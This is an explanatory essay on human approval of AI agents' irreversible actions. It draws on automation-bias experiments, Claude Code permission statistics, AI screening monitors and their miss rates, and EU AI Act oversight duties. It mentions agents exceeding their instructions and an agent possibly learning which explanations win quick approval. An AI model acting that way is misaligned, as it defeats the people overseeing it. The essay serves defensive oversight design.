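Isolation makes the agent wait for a person to approve its actions. If the agent proposes a deletion at 6 p.m. on Friday and the engineer answers at 9 a.m. on Monday, the request waits 63 hours. If "orders_old" costs $3 a day to store, the delay costs less than $8, which is trivial compared with losing the tax records. The same delay could be very expensive if the agent were asking to restart a failed payment system. The company should have a second approver on call for urgent actions and let the agent do reversible repairs under a narrow standing grant.

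AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that reviewing everything the same way "slows every routine action to a crawl". It recommends an automated check that removes policy-breaking requests before they reach a person. This saves the engineer from reading requests that the gate would refuse anyway.

Waiting can also break software designed to get an immediate answer. On one AWS service for running agents, a program that stops until the reviewer responds may also stop answering health checks, and the service then ends the session after 15 minutes. Developers have to run the wait in the background so that the agent can resume later. An unanswered request can also stall the agent indefinitely, so AWS recommends setting a time limit and normally blocking the action when it expires.

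Short-lived credentials can expire before an action finishes. If moving a large database takes 40 minutes and the credential expires after five, the move may stop halfway and leave the data in a worse state than before. The gate should set the expiry time to suit the action. Removing permanent passwords will also break existing scripts that depend on them, so the company needs to find those scripts first.

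The gate may also fail. If it is the only route to deletion, nobody can delete anything until someone repairs it. The company can keep an emergency credential for its staff on a device in a safe, well away from any computer the agent uses. Using the credential should alert several people at once, so that its use is noticed, just as a broken seal wire on a weapon control shows that someone may have used the control.

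The most serious drawback may be that people avoid the gate. An engineer who is tired of waiting could put her own administrator password into the agent's configuration, which would defeat the design. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar shortcut, in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions appear under the agent's trusted identity. The example is hypothetical, so it does not show how common such shortcuts are.

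The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this strictly would give its agent no way to delete production data and would have little need for hardware-confirmed approvals. Many companies will probably find that too restrictive. Isolation is easiest to justify for the few actions that could cause serious, lasting harm. If the full layout also applied to routine calls, staff would have a strong reason to look for a way round it.

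A company can detect many shortcuts around the approval gate by comparing two records that the agent can't edit. The database's log lists every deletion, and the gate's record lists every signed approval. If there are three deletions in a day but only two approvals, somebody has bypassed the gate. It could be an attacker or a colleague in a hurry. In either case, the company should find and remove the credential that allowed the deletion. If a colleague did it, the company should also find out why the approved route was too slow.

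## What rubber-stamping and automation bias do to the guarantee

Suppose the company has built the layout described above, and the agent again proposes deleting "orders_old". The engineer's phone shows that Finance owns the database and that there is no backup. She approves the request with her security key, and the gate deletes the database. Her signature is good evidence that a person approved this exact deletion, but not that she understood it and meant to approve it.

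She may have been rubber-stamping, which means routinely approving requests without examining them. In that case, she couldn't have told a colleague a minute later who owned the database. Or she may have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. In that case, she read the description and wondered why Finance would keep data it didn't need, but assumed the database was unused because the agent had listed it that way.

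Rubber-stamping and automation bias produce the same signature but have different causes. A better description is useless to an approver who doesn't read it, and a 30-second wait before approval does little with an approver who will trust the agent anyway.

### Carrying out an order and judging a request

A bomber crew faces less of this problem because it doesn't decide whether to use the weapon. In the United States, the President makes that decision, and the order reaches the crew through the chain of command. The crew has to check that the order is genuine, but it doesn't have to judge whether the attack is wise. It must therefore insert the separated component deliberately, and the signal doesn't need to reflect any further judgement by the crew.

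The crew could rehearse the procedure until they could do it without thinking, without weakening the signal, provided the component stayed out of the reader until a real order arrived. Practice would also help the crew enter the signal quickly and accurately.

Practice has the opposite effect on the engineer. She asked the agent to reduce the cloud bill, but nobody had decided to delete "orders_old" before the agent proposed it. She has to judge the proposal, and the same touch both records her judgement and carries it out. The more automatic that touch becomes, the weaker it is as evidence that she judged the proposal at all.

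A company can sometimes separate the two roles. If Finance and the engineering team agree at a meeting to delete 14 named databases, and the gate holds that list, the engineer's touch only has to start the deletions. This works when people know in advance what they want. But much of an agent's value comes from proposing actions nobody has considered yet, and someone still has to review those proposals.

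Even with the roles separated, the judge can still be wrong. A crew would carry out an order from deceived leaders as deliberately as any other order. Automation bias could mislead those leaders if their advisers relied too heavily on an AI system's assessment of a crisis.

### Deferring to a machine that people know is fallible

In the best-known experiment on automation bias, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not.

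The flights contained 100 events that needed a response. The aid failed to announce six of them and recommended the wrong response to another six. The students could have got all 12 right by checking the gauges and the map.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid gave no announcement | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | Not applicable |
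| Correct responses to all events | 89 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages for the version that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. One passage of the NASA report puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but their average of 2.44 misses implies 59%.

The aid improved the students' overall performance, so a company that cared only about the average would want it. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students who used it scored almost exactly the same, which is a poor result for a safeguard. An approver is there to catch the agent's mistakes, and one who is only about as accurate as the agent may catch few of them.

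Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain this, because on average the students thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors, although this correlation doesn't establish what caused them. These results suggest that reminding approvers that an agent can make mistakes may achieve little, because they may believe the reminder and still defer to the agent.

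Skitka considers two explanations for why people follow a wrong recommendation. They may never look at the other evidence, which is close to rubber-stamping, or they may see it and give it too little weight, which is deference in the strict sense. Neither a record of which buttons the students pressed nor a log of approvals is enough to tell which happened.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the aircraft's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Approvers could similarly tell their company that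 they check requests carefully, even if they don't in practice.

Skitka's second experiment used 144 students to test several measures that a company might try. Some students worked alone and others in pairs, with the second member of each pair also solving multiplication problems. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong recommendations as the students who worked alone. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation nor telling students that they must check each one made a difference. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

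The result for pairs matters to any company that plans to make approvals safer by requiring two people. At Bybit, several signers all relied on the same false display, but both students in this study had accurate gauges, and the second person still added no measurable protection. That person was busy with other work, as second approvers in companies usually are.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Skitka's training result is consistent with this, because students who had been warned still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations.

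Background knowledge may still affect automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with a national security setting. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

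*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The academy group had better calibrated views of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias, which the study links to training in decision-making and AI. It warns that reducing automation bias doesn't necessarily reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. An approver who refuses every request out of distrust for the agent also fails to judge the requests.

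These experiments are an imperfect guide to how people approve an agent's actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview-style study of software developers, notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. The aid in Skitka's simulator was also wrong on 12 events in 100, so the students had regular reasons to doubt it. An agent that makes one harmful request in several thousand would give its approver almost no reason to doubt it.

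### What people do with an agent's requests

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until August 2026, it asked users by default before running a command or modifying a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the constant clicking led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Users rejected 39% of prompts that presented a plan instead of a single command.

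Anthropic also ran a controlled trial with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, which uses an AI model to block risky actions, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands.

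The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may have included more careless people.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which it published to support making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code or customers were at risk. People guarding their own production database would probably be more careful. On the other hand, anyone who read the planted command could see that it was dangerous, while the deletion of "orders_old" looks harmless unless the approver knows about the tax audit.

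The published counts also suggest that the testers would have added little to the automated check. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or about 5%. They caught nearly 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. They may have done worse on the missed commands because a command that looks safe to a person is also more likely to pass the automated check.

Evidence from ordinary use points in the same direction but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

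Many users had stopped reviewing each command. As of June 2026, 62% had at some point turned off the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. These choices are standing grants, and most are probably far broader than those AWS recommends.

As people gain experience with an agent, they become more willing to let it proceed without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (periods of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving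 each step to watching for trouble.

That is a reasonable way to supervise work that people can undo. If the agent starts rewriting the wrong file, the user can stop it and restore the old version, but interrupting doesn't help with a permanent deletion that takes half a second. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. Anthropic attributes 32% of interruptions to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive.

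The same research suggests that few actions need a decision in advance. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's customers, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. An AI model classified the calls, so the figure is rough, but at that rate an agent making 200 calls a day would take fewer than two irreversible actions. That is close to the two calls a day that needed hardware-confirmed approval in the earlier example.

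### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate may only mean that most requests are fine, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, an engineer who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.99%, while one who never looked would approve 100%. Over a year of 73,000 requests, they would differ by about seven approvals, too few to see in a chart of approval rates.

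An approval rate of 97% is lower than the perfect engineer's. An engineer could have this rate because she catches every harmful request and also turns down many harmless ones when she prefers a different approach, or because she refuses 3% of requests at random and so catches 3% of the harmful ones. The company can't tell from the rate alone which engineer it has.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative because it shows that users do push back on some requests. But attention only partly explains the difference between 3% and 39%, since people often reject plans as a matter of taste, and there is less to dislike about a command that lists the files in a folder.

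Other data could distinguish an approver who judges from one who doesn't, and could also separate rubber-stamping from automation bias:

| Measurement | Approver who judges | Rubber-stamping | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before approving | Longer for complicated or risky requests | A second or two for everything | May be long |
| Facts in the request | Can recall them afterwards | Can't recall them | Can recall them |
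| Harmful requests, with the agent's recommendation shown | Refuses most | Approves nearly all | Approves many |
| Harmful requests, with no recommendation shown | Refuses most | Approves nearly all | Refuses more of them |

Approval time is the easiest of these to collect. At 240 words a minute, reading a 60-word description takes 15 seconds, so an approval after two seconds is good evidence that the engineer didn't read it. A longer time is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been answering a colleague.

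The most useful number is the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses. To calculate it, the company needs requests it knows to be harmful. It can look for them afterwards by having an independent reviewer examine a sample of approved actions, but if one in 10,000 of those actions is harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about nine times in ten. Planting a request known to be harmful, as in Anthropic's trial, gives an answer much sooner.

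Experiments on supervision can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight tasks alone and supervised an AI agent on eight others, on websites with manipulative designs. Letting the playback of the agent's actions continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. A participant whose mind had wandered would therefore have registered the same approval as one who had checked every step.

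A catch rate also depends on what counts as harmful. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that researchers evaluating approval systems wrongly assume that there is an objective fact about which actions are risky and that the reviewer is a perfect judge who is always available. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether to delete an unused database with no backup. A company should therefore have several people label its test cases, and be cautious about a catch rate based on cases they label differently.

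### Seven harmful requests a year

Suppose the company skips the sorting described earlier and sends the engineer all 200 of the agent's daily requests, or 73,000 a year. If one in 10,000 would do serious damage, she receives about seven of those a year. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but a company can replace it with its own estimate.

If the engineer catches 30% of the harmful requests, she refuses about two a year and approves about five. Each of those five has a genuine touch, a fresh nonce and a valid signature over the exact action. The table compares this assumption with the catch rates from Anthropic's trial:

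| Catch rate | Harmful requests refused a year | Harmful requests approved a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (assumed) | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 17% (early in a session) | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 0.4 | 6.9 |

At 200 requests a day, the engineer would pass her fiftieth a quarter of the way through the day. If she caught 17% of harmful requests before that point and 5% afterwards, she would catch 8% on average and approve 6.7 of the 7.3 harmful requests.

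Stronger cryptography would not change these numbers, because the engineer signed all of these requests herself. To reduce harmful approvals to one every ten years, she would have to catch 98.6% of harmful requests, or the agent would have to make far fewer of them.

The same figures help explain why an approver stops looking. A harmful request arrives once every 50 days on average, after thousands of harmless ones. If the engineer spent two minutes reading each request, she would read for 333 hours for every harmful one she received. If she also wrongly refused 1% of the harmless ones, she would block about 730 useful actions a year to stop two bad ones, and her colleagues would notice the blocked actions. Nearly everything in her daily work rewards her for approving faster.

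Asking her about more actions can therefore make the company less safe. Turan treats human attention as a limited resource that each approval request uses up. In Turan's model of a reviewer who tires, more requests help up to a point and then do harm (an inverted-U curve). Turan offers this model result as a reason to study real reviewers, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen. Suppose the gate sends the engineer only the 12 riskiest requests a day, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. If she now has time to think and catches half of those, she stops 40% of all harmful requests, compared with 30% when she saw everything.

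These sums make the generous assumption that all harmful requests are equally likely to get past her. An attacker would choose requests that look routine, send them late in the day, or repeat them until she gave in, as Uber's attacker did. An agent trying to finish its task might learn which explanations get a quick approval. Either way, her catch rate for the requests that matter most could be well below her average.

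Given the results of Anthropic's trial, a company might prefer to replace the engineer with an automated check. A check that caught 89% of harmful requests would let through about 0.8 a year instead of five. But its approval would not be evidence that any person wanted the action, so the approval path would no longer support even the weakest of the three claims. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

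The company could use both: the automated check would block what it can, and the engineer would review the rest. If she did no better than Anthropic's testers on the commands the automated check missed, she would stop one more harmful request about every 24 years. She could do much better on requests like the deletion of "orders_old", where the danger depends on something she may know and the software doesn't.

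## Designing requests that people will judge

How often an approver catches a bad request depends partly on how many requests she gets, what they show her and what she has to do before approving, all of which a company can change. Researchers have tested some of these changes on people supervising AI agents, but much of the evidence comes from studies of security warnings and from laboratory tasks.

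### Asking less often

Sorting actions by risk removes many requests, and a sandbox can remove more. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run commands without asking because it can reach only what the company allows. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, which would cut 200 requests a day to 32.

The sandbox needs maintenance, since somebody has to configure it for each new capability. Anthropic also warns that a sandboxed agent with network access can still leak any data it can read. The production database is outside the sandbox, so the engineer would still have to judge the deletion of "orders_old".

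Reducing the number of requests may not be enough to make people judge them better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. In another, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. The second group spent longer on each prompt (about 12 seconds, compared with eight) but blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions (53.9%, compared with 59.6%). The difference in blocking could be due to chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

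A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, even though it may feel cautious.

The same study suggests that software could look for patterns in repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure instead of preference. If the engineer approved 20 deletions without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would allow future deletions even though she had never evaluated the earlier ones.

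### Describing consequences

Most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even a short command can be hard to judge. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). Uninformative prompts contributed to the incidents in 31 of the 290 reports examined in that paper.

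The best test of better descriptions comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs:

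| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

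Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The consequence statement seems to have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. It made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either design. People took about twice as long with the consequence statement as with the short description, and refused slightly more legitimate requests. Approvers at work see far fewer unsafe requests, so they would probably catch a smaller share of them.

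Extra explanation doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. Leaving out part of an explanation to make people think is not clearly better. In the two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (264 and 210 people), partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more.

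### Two requests for the same deletion

A poor request to delete "orders_old" might look like this:

> **The agent needs your permission**
>
> `clouddb delete --id db-7f3a91 --no-final-backup`
>
> Removes a redundant database to save money.
>
> Buttons: Approve · Always allow · Deny

A better one would be:

> **Permanently delete the database orders_old?**
>
> - **What you will lose:** 212 GB of order records. There is no backup, so nobody can restore them.
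> - **Owner:** Finance. **Last read:** 94 days ago.
> - **Not known:** whether Finance still needs the records.
> - **Saving:** $3 a day.
> - **Your instruction to the agent:** "Reduce our cloud-computing bill."
> - **The agent's reason (unchecked):** "This database is redundant."
>
> To delete it, type the name of the team that owns it, then touch your security key.
>
> Buttons: Keep · Ask Finance · Move to 30-day storage · Delete permanently

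| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The database's name and "permanently delete" replace the command | The engineer may not recognise `db-7f3a91` or realise what `--no-final-backup` does |
| The loss comes first, with the fact that nobody can undo it | This is the main reason to hesitate |
| The owner and last use come from an inventory the agent can't edit | She can compare the agent's claim with independent facts |
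| The request lists what is not known | If this line were missing, she might assume that someone had checked |
| The saving appears as an amount | She can weigh $3 a day against a permanent loss |
| The request quotes her instruction | She can see that she asked for savings and never mentioned deleting anything |
| The agent's reason comes last, marked as unchecked | A persuasive reason is less likely to shape how she reads the facts |
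| She has to type the owner's name | She has to find the fact most likely to make her ask someone |
| She can ask Finance or choose reversible storage | She can avoid the risk without abandoning the saving |
| "Always allow" is gone | One deletion is a poor basis for a standing grant |

Several of these changes follow principles that Hossain and colleagues propose: restate the user's intent, show the exact action, state the combined consequence and make every claim checkable. Nobody has tested this request. It also doesn't mention the tax audit, because the audit isn't in the inventory, so "Ask Finance" may be more useful than any of the wording.

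### Making the approver do some work

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Most participants had help from a simulated AI that identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The three forcing designs made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

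When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the other group. But people with no AI help chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm from wrong suggestions. People also found these designs more complex. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from them.

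Later results are mixed. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forced pauses reduced overreliance when people's trust in the AI was high. But *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study closer to agent approval, in which 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Those who had to identify a plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who had to consider what would happen if a step changed, but neither group differed reliably from people given no such exercise. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company shouldn't choose a design by asking approvers which they prefer.

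The **forced delay** that Buçinca and colleagues tested came before participants saw the AI's suggestion, so they could form their own view. A countdown on the "approve" button differs because the engineer has already seen the agent's proposal, and she might spend the 30 seconds reading email. A closer copy would show her the facts about "orders_old" and ask whether the company should keep it, before revealing the proposal. A 30-second delay adds up to six minutes a day for 12 requests, but 100 minutes for 200.

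**Entering a detail.** In *Your Attention Please*, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) tested warnings that blocked a risky choice until people had engaged with the key information, for example by typing it. They first accustomed participants to a dialog in which one field didn't matter, then put critical information in that field. Participants with these warnings were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with an ordinary dialog. There seems to be no comparable test with agent requests. It probably matters which detail people have to enter, since the engineer can copy "orders_old" from the heading without thinking. For a payment, she could type the amount from the original invoice, which would also expose a false amount on the screen.

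Requiring approvers to **state a reason** might reduce errors, but the evidence is indirect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Writing a reason might create similar accountability, but not if the approver writes "OK, unused" every time. It makes sense to require reasons only for the few most serious actions, and to have someone read a sample of them.

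Any of these designs could become routine. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of a privacy tool, who accepted it more readily the more it resembled a software licence agreement. But people don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings, which are often false alarms. Approvers may similarly learn to ignore a special warning if the company attaches it to harmless requests.

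### Changing who approves, and how much

A second approver is most useful if she knows something the first doesn't. In Skitka's experiment, described earlier, pairs of students with the same information did no better than individuals. A colleague in Finance is more likely to remember the tax audit than another cloud engineer is. The second approver should decide without seeing the first approver's answer. Adding her doubles the work and causes delay, and no published trial seems to have measured how many more harmful agent requests a second approver catches.

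The case for limiting each approver's load rests mainly on Anthropic's trial, in which testers did worse later in a session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, hypothesizes that people review less closely as requests accumulate, but leaves this to be tested. No direct evidence supports any particular daily limit or rotating approvers. Rotation gives people a rest but may send a request to someone who knows less about the system.

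Training alone has had modest results, as Skitka's experiment showed. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand did. Training may be more useful if it covers the company's own systems, such as which databases hold records the company must legally keep.

The company can insert seeded tests, which are harmless requests that ought to be refused, to measure whether approvers notice them. The tests might also keep approvers alert by making such requests less rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. With 12 real requests a day and one seeded test a week, about one request in 85 would be a test. It is unknown whether this helps approvers catch real harmful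 requests from agents. The tests also take up approvers' time and may feel like traps, so the company should tell staff that it uses them.

### Screening requests with a second AI model

Anthropic's auto mode is the best-documented system in which an AI model screens an agent's actions. According to Anthropic, a fast filter checks each potentially risky action and errs towards blocking it. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully. The screen receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

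In Anthropic's first published tests, the full screen wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screen identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

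Later results are better, including those from the trial described earlier. Anthropic reports that after changes prompted by outside testers, the miss rate on their artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

An independent test produced much worse figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results: the system missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and stopped 22 of 111 legitimate ones (20%). Some of the misses were file edits that the system never screened, but it still missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did screen. The test used an early version of the system, and an AI model did most of the labelling. Ambiguous requests are also harder than average, but they are relevant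 here because "reduce our cloud-computing bill" is vague too.

An approver may review a request less carefully if she knows that a screen has already checked it. No published experiment appears to have tested this with agent approvals, but the evidence on automation bias makes it likely. Hossain and colleagues raise the same concern about their own consequence statements and call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong statements.

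Like the sorting of actions, the screen should only add restrictions, and it should not label the requests it passes "checked" or "safe". The engineer will probably still know the screen exists, so seeded tests should include requests it has passed. If the screen's result is uncertain, the request should show what is missing, such as confirmation from Finance, instead of a risk score she can't check.

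### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, a legal concern. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometrics such as faces, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

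Whether these duties apply depends on what the system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but one that deletes unused databases usually would not. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law in force from 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, The National Law Review reported that month.

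Skitka's first experiment suggests that awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. They want technical standards to draw on current research and to hold both providers and users of the systems accountable. That would mean examining the engineer's workload and approval screen as well as her training.

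### Blame without control

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 of them and argues that people generally can't do the oversight the policies require. As a result, he says, the policies create a false sense of security, help to legitimise faulty systems, and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.

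Later writers have mostly accepted Green's evidence and tried to specify what better oversight would need. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes rules that assume overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, including collective decisions and regular review of overseers' mandates. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate understanding of the situation, control over their own actions and suitable intentions.

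The approval path in this example could easily produce the result Green fears. The company could use the engineer's signature to blame her for the loss of "orders_old", even though she didn't choose the wording of the request, the number of requests she received or her deadline.

Green's argument is strongest where approval is the only safeguard. It doesn't justify letting a company's agent delete databases alone, because a required signature still keeps the agent from acting without a person. But the company should have to show that its approvers can do the job. It should also record the screen the engineer saw, her workload that day and her results on seeded tests, so that investigators can examine the conditions of the approval as well as the signature. If the company knows that its approvers catch only one harmful request in seven and changes nothing, it bears most of the responsibility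 for the next bad deletion.

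## Testing an approval path and stating what it assures

Sandia's engineers do not rely on tests alone to show that a warhead meets its limit of one in a million. Donnell writes that it is "impossible to test-in safety". Realistic accident tests destroy the hardware and cost too much, the facilities for some of them don't exist, and no number of tests could cover every possible accident. Wolfgang estimates that verifying a single safety system to one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, far more than the weapons would ever need. Weapons had survived several real fires and crashes by the late 1960s, but according to Weaver, these were too few to calculate how the next one would end.

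Sandia therefore relies mainly on the design. Donnell wants safety features to be few, passive and verifiable, and to fail safe. A passive feature protects without acting, as a strong link does when it has no power. In an AI approval path, withholding delete permission from an agent's account is passive, because the database stays protected even if the company's monitoring software has crashed. A program that watches for deletions and cancels them is active, and protects the database only if it is running and reacts fast enough.

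Independent review is the other part of Sandia's approach. The designers alone have to prove that the design is safe, and reviewers inside and outside the organisation challenge their proof. A company can do the same. The team that built the gate writes down why nobody can delete a database without approval, and someone who doesn't report to that team tries to prove them wrong. Even if the reviewer finds no flaw, the builders' own argument still has to show that the gate works.

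### How many clean tests a claim needs

Tests can still put an upper limit on a failure rate. If an approver's true miss rate were 1%, she would have about a 5% chance of catching 300 seeded test requests in a row. Catching all 300 therefore supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. In general, *n* tests without a miss support a rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who might conclude that a complication they had not yet had would never happen.

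| Tests without a miss | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence | Time needed at one test a week |
|---|---|---|
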